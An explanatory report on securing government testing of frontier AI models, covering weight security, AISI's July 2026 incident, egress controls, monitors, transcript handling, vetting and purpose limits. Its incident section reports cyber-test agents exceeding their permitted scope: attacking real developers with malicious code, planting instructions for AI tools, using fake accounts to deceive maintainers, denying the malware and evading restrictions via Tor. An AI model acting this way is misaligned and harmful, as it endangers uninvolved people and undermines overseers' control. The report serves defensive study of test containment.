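*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels (SL) for developers that want to protect their weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker it should stop. The right-hand column below adapts these levels to government testing, which RAND's levels don't address.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Where it could apply in testing |
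| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Nowhere that involves elevated access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Harmless questions to the public version |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Hosted safeguard-free variants of released models, and their transcripts |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Unreleased models with strong cyber or biological abilities, and any weights on a tester's network |
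| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights whose theft would give a rival state a lasting lead |

SL3 and SL4 are the useful ones. A tester with hosted access holds no weights, so SL3 would apply to its accounts, sandboxes and records. A tester that receives weights should meet at least the level that the developer meets, because a thief will go for the worse-guarded copy. (An institute that belongs to a government may also have to follow that government's own security standards.)

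RAND recommends limiting how much data can physically leave the network that holds the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits (a guess, since developers rarely publish the size), a thief would need 2 hours and 13 minutes to copy them at one gigabit per second, but 93 days at one megabit per second. A test account limited to 100,000 output tokens a minute needs only about 0.05 megabits per second, at four bytes per token. A developer or tester could therefore limit the line to one megabit per second without the testing staff noticing, even if their token limit were raised tenfold, though this would not stop somebody from carrying the weights out on a disk.

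RAND's levels all assume that the attacker is a person who wants the weights. In July 2026 AISI had a serious security incident in which nobody stole anything and no staff member misused an account.

### AISI's incident of 25–28 July 2026

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It did 122 runs on them with seven models, including 43 with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to take over three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag, a hidden piece of data that proves success. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off.

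In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations or used real outside services without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions happened in a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's, about a fifth of its total. That fraction is a poor estimate of how often it would do this again, because the runs influenced one another. One agent posted public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

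The worst sequence was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that the target is expected to use. While looking for a way into the range, Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of chance matches in keywords and DNS records (the system that turns names into internet addresses), according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The model then proposed a change to a real open-source project that looked like a fix for a crash but contained malicious code.

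Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduces the 34.5-hour timeline from AISI's technical paper, INC-2026-07-28-01. The agent hid instructions for AI coding tools in a bug report. It emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names and sent them five files through a transfer service. A suspicious outsider ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent then briefly had access to that environment. After someone warned publicly that the proposed change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong, and it planned to wait a few minutes so the two posts wouldn't look coordinated. A human maintainer refused the change.

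GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. Besides reusing the exposed GitHub token, it set up a DNS server in its own test environment, loaded it with code meant to exploit a known flaw in the range's software, and used a public tunnelling service to make the server reachable from the internet. The set-up didn't work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

AISI caught this because the Mythos 5 agent used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around GitHub's restrictions. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor. The testing team found the malicious code change, declared an incident, stopped the related evaluations and cut internal access to its most capable models. Within about an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had begun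 on 25 July, three days before the alert, and might have gone on for longer if the agent had used ordinary connections.

AISI told GitHub and the other affected parties, and its investigation has found no real-world harm. OpenAI says it heard from AISI on 3 August, six days after the discovery and a day before both published their accounts. A developer may want its agreement with a tester to set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, because another institute could be running the same model in a similar set-up.

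### Why it happened

AISI gives four causes. First, the agents kept looking for a way through a difficult task. Second, in some runs a misconfigured prompt misled the agent into believing that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. Third, the agents had open internet access, and AISI had no purpose-built live monitoring for the evaluation. Fourth, AISI had not told the agents not to use the internet or deceive people to get the flag, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told. AISI admits that it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reassess it.

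Developers and testers may also have understood the arrangements differently. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, leaving ambiguities in how each side expected tests with internet access to run. OpenAI's own post stops short of saying this, but the review it announced covers what two sides would need to settle in writing: scope, isolation, handling of credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test, and whom to notify.

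Willison was surprised that AISI ran these agents without any network sandboxing, but not by the result. His criticism is a little unfair, because AISI did use virtual machines to isolate the agents from the rest of its systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. However, that isolation protected only AISI, not the maintainers of an open-source project who had never heard of the test.

A government institute that holds an unfiltered model could therefore be a source of attacks on outsiders, even if its staff are honest and its accounts are secure. The RUSI taxonomy of risks lists a human attacker for every risk except accidental exposure, and this incident does not fit well in any of its rows. A developer deciding whether to grant cyber access should ask what the tester's machines can reach as well as who can log in to them.

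Better instructions would help, but they can't be the only barrier. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident from the moment before the agent submitted its malicious code, with another program inventing the responses so that nothing reached the internet. They added up to 16 notes to the agent's summary of its earlier work, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 notes, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three runs out of 25 (12%). A rule in the original prompt might have done better than one in a summary, but 12% is still far too high for a test with dozens of runs.

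Replacing the model wouldn't have solved the problem either. In the same replays, Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never continued the attack, and it may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test of its alignment. This comparison excludes GPT-6 Astra, which recognised the simulation too often for its results to be informative. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, six of eight models at least sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

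### Controlling what leaves the test environment

AISI gave its agents internet access. In two private-sector cases from the same month, models reached the internet without anyone intending them to. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) compares the two cases. OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in a proxy and then broke into Hugging Face, while Anthropic's models got online because a misconfiguration in a contractor's environment had left the connection open. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies the contractor as Irregular.

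The safest rule for outbound connections is to block all of them except those to particular destinations. A list of forbidden sites would have failed in July, because Tor hides the destination and nobody could have guessed every site an agent might use. Blocking incoming connections wouldn't have been enough either, because a tunnelling service has the machine inside open a connection to the outside, through which outsiders can then reach it.

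| What the agents did in July | What would probably have stopped it | What the control costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed malicious code and posted from fake accounts on GitHub | A local copy of the tools the task needs, with no connection to the live site | The agent can't fetch a tool that nobody anticipated |
| Emailed maintainers and sent them files | A list of allowed destinations | Someone has to maintain the list |
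| Used Tor | The same list | None, for most tests |
| Exposed a DNS server through a tunnel | The same list, plus a DNS service that answers only for names inside the range | Attacks that need an outside server need a simulated one |
| Reused tokens and accounts left by other agents | A fresh environment for each run, with no shared place to write | Runs can't build on each other's work |

DNS needs its own control because testers easily forget it. A machine with every website blocked can often still look up domain names, and an agent can hide data in the names it looks up, which then reach whoever runs the server that answers. Letting an agent download from a site but not post to it is a reasonable compromise, although a download request can itself carry an attack on a badly secured server.

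The program that enforces the list is also a target, as OpenAI's case shows. According to ITPro, Anthropic now requires outside testers to have the model look for flaws in the sandbox, under close human supervision, before a test begins.

An agent also learns about the tester from the machine it works on. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of its research history. Testers should remove staff names, old files and credentials from the machine before the test, because an agent with an outbound connection could publish whatever is left.

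Blocking rules work best with a monitor that can stop an agent in time. Anthropic has built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Such a monitor needs a very low false alarm rate, because a single false alarm ends the task. A monitor that wrongly flags one step in a thousand will needlessly end 39% of attempts that take 500 steps. At one step in ten thousand, it will end 5%.

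A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also be misled by the model's mistaken beliefs. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified an attack by claiming on bad evidence that its target was simulated. For example, it took a CLAUDE.md file (instructions for an AI coding assistant) as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of its incidents because such reasoning made the action look legitimate. A rule that blocks any connection to an address outside the range doesn't depend on what the model believes about that address.

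### When a test may use the internet

AISI had a good reason to allow internet access. An agent that can't fetch tools or look up newly published flaws may fail at an attack it could carry out in the real world, so the test would understate the danger. Simulating the internet avoids the risk to outsiders, but the most capable models may recognise a simulation and behave differently, as GPT-6 Astra's exclusion from the replays suggests.

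Testers don't need live access to find out whether a model will attack bystanders. The simulated scenarios revealed this behavior in most of the models tested, at no risk to anyone. The remaining argument for live access concerns tools, most of which testers can copy onto a local server beforehand. The people a live test puts at risk also have no say in it. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only the vigilance of individual people prevented a worse outcome.

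AISI hasn't ruled out live access, but it now expects to justify it each time. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its network controls, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed how it designs evaluations, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. It then resumed most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also promised to check that tasks can be solved by the intended route, since impossible tasks seem to push agents towards solutions that break the rules.

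Anthropic's rules for outside testers are similar. Anyone testing its models with reduced cyber safeguards must keep them in isolated systems with no internet access by default, check the systems beforehand and monitor the models throughout, according to Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. "By default" leaves room for exceptions, and the published accounts don't explain who grants them.

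A workable rule for exceptions would start with a run on the local copy. If the agent fails because it lacks a particular resource, the tester opens that one destination and repeats the run. Full access should be rare and last only while a named person is watching, and that person should approve anything that creates an account, sends a message or uploads a file. In July, such a person would have had to approve the first fake account before the agent could use it. Runs with full access couldn't continue overnight unattended, and a supply-chain attack that takes 34.5 hours would need several shifts of supervisors.

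### Storing the transcripts

The transcripts of a safeguard-free test may contain dangerous instructions, working jailbreaks and working exploits. Agents also collect data that nobody planned to store, such as other people's access tokens or the names and email addresses of the developers Mythos 5 targeted. Transcripts are easier to steal than the weights because they are much smaller. The biology test worked out earlier produces about 35 million tokens, or roughly 140 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Sending that over a one-megabit line would take 19 minutes, while sending the weights would take three months.

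Keeping two versions of the transcripts is better than deleting everything when the test ends, which would remove the danger but also the evidence. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing old evaluations, and AISI has been auditing its past tests for behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. The full transcripts go into an encrypted store with no internet connection, which only a few named people can open. Everyone else works from copies in which a label and a score replace the dangerous passages. AISI and Anthropic did something similar in their joint investigation, where a few researchers on each side saw the unredacted transcripts and a larger group saw redacted ones.

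The full version also needs a deletion date, which should depend on its contents. Unlike a jailbreak or an exploit, a correct answer about a pathogen stays dangerous, so there is a strong case for deleting it as soon as the tester has scored it and a second person has checked the score.

Testers need models to read their transcripts, because nobody can read thousands of long ones by hand, and this makes containment harder. Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to classify the output of every model they tested, including OpenAI's. Their transcripts came from simulations, but a tester that does the same with a real safeguard-free run may be sending one developer's most sensitive outputs to a competitor's servers. The grading model should run under terms both developers have accepted, or on the tester's own machines.

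The grader should also have no tools and no network connection. The transcripts still contain hidden instructions that some of the July agents wrote for any AI system that might read them. A grader that can run commands could follow those instructions.

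## Vetting testing staff and keeping other agencies out

A tester can misuse a model even through a well-guarded account on a sealed network. They might sell the model's answers, pass them to a foreign intelligence service, or use the model for something other than testing because a superior asked them to. Background checks help with dishonest testers, but they don't prevent misuse requested by a superior, because everyone involved may be loyal and acting within the law.

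### What a security clearance checks

A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust someone with secrets. In the United States, the applicant fills in a form about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with official records and interview people who know the applicant. An official then weighs the results under 13 headings, including foreign influence and money trouble. Some agencies also give a polygraph test.

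The UK has several levels of checks. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) covers identity, the right to work, past employment and criminal record, and is technically a pre-employment check rather than a clearance. A Counter-Terrorist Check looks for links to terrorism. A Security Check adds the applicant's finances and is the usual level for regular work with secret material. Developed Vetting, for people who often see top secret material, adds a long interview and conversations with referees.

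These checks mostly examine an applicant's past. They are reasonably good at finding large debts or a hidden tie to a foreign government, but much worse at predicting who will turn dishonest five years later. They are also designed to detect disloyalty to the state, which covers only some of the reasons a tester might misuse a model. A clearance isn't meant to catch a tester who takes a job at a rival developer knowing exactly where another company's filters are weak, or one who lets a curious friend try an unreleased model.

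The US now supplements the first investigation with continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records raise an alert when something changes. In *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, Jamison (2026) reports that contractors complained about how the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most US vetting, handles these alerts. The agency is collecting more information on how it resolves the alerts.

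Clearance is also slow. In September 2026 about 250 recruits were waiting for clearance at CISA, the US cyber defence agency, which is separate from CAISI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A test that lasts 20 working days will end long before a new recruit is cleared, so an institute needs cleared staff before a developer offers it a model. Citizenship and residence rules also make it harder to clear AI researchers, who tend to move between countries. The US rarely clears non-citizens, and the UK normally expects several years' residence.

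### A cleared insider at the CIA

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of documents about the CIA's hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer with a top secret clearance, had taken them almost a year earlier. He had fallen out with a colleague and then with his managers, who removed some of his administrator rights. According to prosecutors, he restored a server to a saved state from a few days earlier, when he still had those rights, copied its backups and deleted the logs. He resigned in November 2016. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered possession of child abuse images. FBI agents had found thousands of these images at his home that his vetting had not uncovered.

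A CIA task force examined the loss in 2017, and Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted part of its report in 2020. The task force couldn't establish how much data was taken, and its estimates ranged from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. Staff had shared administrator passwords, the agency had no effective controls on removable disks, and nobody monitored network users' activity. The agency had also failed to act on warning signs about people with access. The task force admitted that if a hostile state had taken the data and published nothing, the CIA might still not have known about the loss.

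Schulte's method would work on a badly designed test environment. Testers often save a machine's state so that they can repeat a run. If a saved state contains a working credential or an old list of permissions, anyone who can restore that state can regain the old access. The method fails if the developer's server checks permissions on every request, because nobody at the institute can roll that server back.

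The warning signs are harder to act on. Suspending the account of every tester who quarrels with a manager would lead testers to hide their quarrels. It seems fairer to move the person temporarily to work that doesn't need the safeguard-free model, such as building test tasks or scoring redacted transcripts, and to do this routinely enough that nobody takes it as an accusation.

### What AISI and CAISI publish about their people

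AISI has advertised jobs with BPSS as a condition of appointment and a strong preference for people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check. The advertisements mention higher clearance only for particular roles. These requirements are weak for someone who will use a model without safeguards, since the Counter-Terrorist Check was designed for people who work near public figures or vulnerable sites. Security Check would suit the safeguard-free biology and cyber work better, at least because it covers the applicant's finances, though it would slow hiring.

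Less information is available about CAISI. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements doesn't mention clearance, contractors or secondees (people on loan from another employer). Anyone who takes part in a test in a classified environment needs a clearance, so some of the people involved must have one. Neither institute appears to publish how many do.

Both institutes can draw on outsiders. Faculty, a British AI company now owned by the consultancy Accenture, has done contract testing for AISI and works for defence customers. In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and non-profits lend staff to federal agencies. Commercial companies don't qualify, so a developer can't place its own employees at CAISI this way.

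Staff also move between the institutes and the developers. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at CAISI's predecessor, had run OpenAI's alignment team. Elizabeth Kelly, the predecessor's first director, went to Anthropic in 2025. This is unsurprising because few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them learned it at a developer.

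US conflict-of-interest law bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, which can affect anyone who still owns shares in a former employer. It also limits how former officials can lobby the government. The UK has similar rules for civil servants who leave. These rules don't address what people remember, so a tester who has studied one company's list of known vulnerabilities would still know it after joining a competitor.

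An institute could tell the developer which companies each tester has worked for and owns shares in. The developer could then object to a particular person reading its filter designs, but could not stop that person from running the model, because developers would soon use a veto over testers to choose friendly ones. The institute should also close a tester's accounts on the day the tester accepts a job at any developer, instead of on the tester's last working day.

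### Two signatures for the most dangerous runs

Under two-person approval, nobody can start a dangerous run alone. Banks use the same idea for large transfers, and the NSA announced such a rule for its system administrators after Edward Snowden's leak in 2013. For a model test it could work like this:

1. A tester writes a run file that lists the model variant, the tasks, the tools, the permitted network destinations and a cap on requests.
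2. Software computes a fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. A second person reads the file and signs the fingerprint with their own hardware key.
4. The developer's server starts the run only if it receives valid signatures on the same fingerprint from two different people.
5. The approval expires when the run reaches its cap or its end date.

People should approve whole runs rather than individual requests. The biology test worked out earlier has 40 tasks, which a second person could check in under seven hours at ten minutes each. Checking all 35,000 requests at one minute each would take 583 hours. Free exploration doesn't fit a run file because the tester makes up questions along the way, so two people can do that work together at one screen.

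A second signature is worth requiring for only a few actions: realistic weapons questions to a helpful-only model, any run with live internet access, unscreened fine-tuning, and opening the unredacted transcripts. If testers need one for everything, the approver stops reading the files. If a careful approver stops each bad run 70% of the time, a dishonest tester who needs three bad runs will get all three through only 2.7% of the time. If the approver instead signs 95% of files unread, each bad run passes 96.5% of the time, and the tester has a 70% chance of getting ten in a row approved.

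Testers shouldn't choose their own approver, because a dishonest tester would choose a friend or the laziest colleague. Assigning approvers by rota prevents this. Approval is still weak protection against someone who wants only one dangerous answer, since even a careful approver lets a single bad run through 30% of the time.

Two signatures from the same institute also give no protection against an order from above, because the same superior can instruct both people. If someone at the developer gives the second signature, the institute can't run the model for another agency without that person noticing or being deceived. The developer's approver needs to see the variant, the subject, the destinations and the cap, but not the questions, so the test can stay mostly secret. However, the developer can then delay a run it dislikes. Requiring it to approve within one working day or give a written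 reason for refusing would limit that.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment on 12 September, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. These evaluators come from private organisations, so no agency can order them to use a model for its own work. But they are insiders, and their vetting depends on their employer and the developer.

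Part of the case for them is that developers also run models without safeguards. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September that models inside the companies often run before much safety testing and without internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Outsiders can't see this through a test account.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it can reach | Position by early December 2026 |
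| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Company computers, offices and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Six people have access |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow review; needs approval to publish |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Not settled when Anthropic announced it | Early stage in October |
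| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Six people, four-month pilot |
| METR | OpenAI | Checkpoints, training records and misalignment alerts from one large training run | One assessment announced, a second agreed in outline |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests of its trained models | Announced in November |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Announced in November |

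Anthropic gives METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, employee-like access, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may otherwise talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic can require redactions in a few categories set in advance, but it can't veto publication. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

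Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal powers and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

The four assessors OpenAI announced on 16 November have limited access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what it may share with them, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs". Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.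 If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the partners are credible and the work is valuable, but that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. This assessment seems right. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired, says the company overpromised and is quietly withdrawing the pledge.

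OpenAI also limits Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods, and may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that, in return, OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. Apollo has done so, saying by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and researchers at Nightingale said that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

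The companies also worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, reports two measures under discussion: a company's employees would watch the embedded team at work, and nobody embedded at one company could work at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so the ban would presumably apply to individuals, who would have to work in separate teams.

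Government institutes could copy the separation for the people who read filter designs, though a small institute that tests every developer couldn't copy it for all its staff. The observer is a worse idea for them, because a company employee in the room would learn the test questions, and testers who know they are being watched may avoid the lines of inquiry the company would most dislike.

Conflicts of interest are another problem. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

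Evaluators' own systems need protection as well. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through an address that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, and calls both incidents near-misses. The stolen key would have been far more valuable to the attackers if it had given access to an unreleased model.

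### How testing access could serve other purposes

Nobody has publicly shown that a government used its testers' access to a model for anything except testing. Such use could happen in several ways, and the evidence for each differs.

| Route | On record | Conjecture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other agencies' staff use test accounts | Evaluators from across the US government may take part in CAISI's tests | Someone uses a test account for their own agency's work |
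| Weaknesses reach offensive units | Agencies with offensive roles sit close to both institutes | An offensive unit keeps a flaw secret and exploits it |
| An agency keeps an unfiltered model after the test | The US defence department demanded an end to use limits in an operational contract | An agency asks a tester to keep or hand over its variant |
| The state decides who else may have the model | The June 2026 order, and the White House's request in September to withhold models from AISI | The state uses such control to hide unwelcome results |

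The first route starts with the TRAINS Taskforce. When CAISI's predecessor set it up in November 2024, its members included the NSA, the defence department's AI office, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. NIST says that evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through it. Such a group makes sense because the people who know what a real nuclear or biological weapon requires work at those agencies. But an NSA expert who joins a cyber test goes back to the NSA afterwards. If the expert used a shared login, or kept an account after the test, they might return to the very capable model for help with a hard problem in their regular work, without any bad intent.

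One officer, General Joshua Rudd, leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which attacks foreign networks. He therefore decides which models count as covered frontier models under the June executive order, and also commands the units that would most like to use the models' hacking ability.

AISI's ties are similar, if less direct. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became AISI. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped AISI repair its network controls after the July incident, is part of GCHQ. GCHQ also runs offensive operations with the Ministry of Defence through the National Cyber Force, and AISI works with the Ministry's research laboratory. These ties don't show that a finding has gone from AISI to an offensive unit, but they mean that one could get there through few intermediaries.

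Both countries already have a procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. The American one, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, covers flaws in software and hardware, but it isn't clear that a weakness in an AI model's safeguards would count. The process more plausibly covers flaws in ordinary software that a model discovers during a test, and the agency that found them might then argue for keeping them secret.

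The institute's independence affects all of these routes. CAISI's staff reportedly answer informally to a White House office, which gives a developer reason to ask who can give the testers instructions and to put the answer in the agreement.

### The defence department's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence on the third route comes from a dispute about operational use rather than testing. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), and the department used Claude on classified networks. In January 2026 the department decided that its AI contracts should allow any lawful use. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

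Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to cancel the contract if it refused, declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use the 1950 Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model to the military's needs. Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

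The department's argument deserves consideration because Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and a company that sells it a tool doesn't usually get to add its own rules. Anthropic answered that the law hasn't caught up with what AI makes possible, particularly in combining scattered data about citizens, and that current models aren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own.

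The limits were in a contract, and the model's refusal training gave them some technical support. The safeguard-free variants used for testing have no such support. An agency that wanted a model that would do whatever it asked would have an obvious reason to request the variant a developer had already built for the government's testers, since that would be much quicker than forcing the company to retrain a model. There is no public sign that anyone in the department asked CAISI for one. But the dispute shows that a US agency was willing to threaten compulsion over use limits, so developers can't dismiss the possibility of such a request.

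### The June 2026 order and foreign testers

The American order of 12 June 2026 against foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came days after the executive order on frontier models, according to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026). It is unclear whether it cut off foreign government testers. On a literal reading it did, because almost all of AISI's staff are foreign nationals to the United States, and the press accounts mention no exception for them. It would also have covered a foreign secondee at an American institute, since it extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. ENISA lost its access to the earlier preview version, so at least one foreign public body was affected. But AISI was running Mythos 5 in its cyber range by 25 July, so any interruption there lasted about six weeks at most.

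An institute outside the United States should still ask for a clause requiring the developer to give notice before cutting off access, although a government order would probably override it.

### Sharing findings without sharing logins

Agencies kept out of the test accounts still need to learn relevant results, and sharing those results is much of the reason a testing institute exists. If a test shows that a model can take over a badly secured network without help, the people who defend hospitals and power companies need to know, ideally before the model's release. A health ministry needs to know whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

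Testers also can't always tell how serious a finding is. According to OpenAI, CAISI's team at first thought the two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker, and learned otherwise only after further analysis. A specialist from another agency might have realized this sooner, or seen something that CAISI missed.

But for most purposes a defender doesn't need the model itself, only a report of what the model did, how often it succeeded, what the target network looked like and which defences stopped it. An agency with further questions can send them to the institute, whose staff run the tests and return the answers. The agency waits longer than it would with its own login, and the institute has to rank requests, but this seems worthwhile because each request also leaves a record of who asked what.

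Working exploits are hard to handle because they are both test findings and weapons. The institute could send an exploit first to whoever can fix the flaw, and give other agencies only enough detail to detect or block an attack. The agreement with the developer should state this, so that no one can later claim a flaw that a model found during a test as government property. Intelligence agencies could use some of these flaws against real adversaries and will object to this arrangement, but the exploits they hold can leak. EternalBlue, an exploit developed by the US National Security Agency, leaked in 2017 and was used in the WannaCry ransomware attack that year.

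Agencies that want to use a model, rather than learn about it, should get it under a separate contract. Blaze News reports that an official told the Associated Press the Mythos exercise Senator Warner described took place through Project Glasswing. That exercise tested the networks rather than the model, and people easily confuse the two because both are called "testing". Anthropic has also built Claude Gov models for national security customers, which refuse less often when handling classified material. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes a programme for cyber defenders that asks for extra identification and a professional reason, and OpenAI admits that these checks won't prevent all misuse.

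A separate contract gives another agency its own accounts, limits and record of use. It also removes the agency's best excuse for borrowing a tester's login, that it had no other way to get the work done.

### Writing a purpose limit, and what to do if someone breaks it

A purpose limit is a rule that people with testing access may use it for testing and nothing else. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), written for outside safety researchers, contain a short version. Researchers may use the early models only for safety research and may not share their access, and OpenAI may review what they ask and stop the access. A government tester whose questions are secret is unlikely to accept the review, so its agreement has to rely on other terms. It should at least cover these points:

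1. The permitted use, which is to answer the written test questions. Intelligence, police and military work are excluded even when they are lawful.
2. The people, by name and home agency. Anyone on loan from another agency signs the same terms and uses their own account.
3. The targets. Nobody may point the model at a system outside the test environment.
4. The end. The institute confirms in writing that it has kept no model, credential or fine-tuned copy, and nobody may extend the access for another purpose.
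5. Requests from others. If another part of the government asks for the access, the institute tells the developer within a few days.

The fifth point may conflict with secrecy law, which could bar the institute from mentioning a classified request. To get around this, the institute's head could sign a statement every month that nobody has made such a request. If the statement fails to arrive, the developer infers that someone may have made one and closes the accounts. Some internet companies have used the same device, known as a warrant canary, for secret demands for user data. Courts have hardly tested it, and a government could order an official to keep signing.

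If the developer learns that someone has broken the limit, its quickest remedy is to cancel the credentials, which works only while the developer hosts the model. It can then ask for a written explanation, withhold the next model until it gets one, and complain to the institute's oversight body, which for CAISI is the Commerce Department's inspector general. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job, but that law covers disclosure and may not apply to an official who only uses the model.

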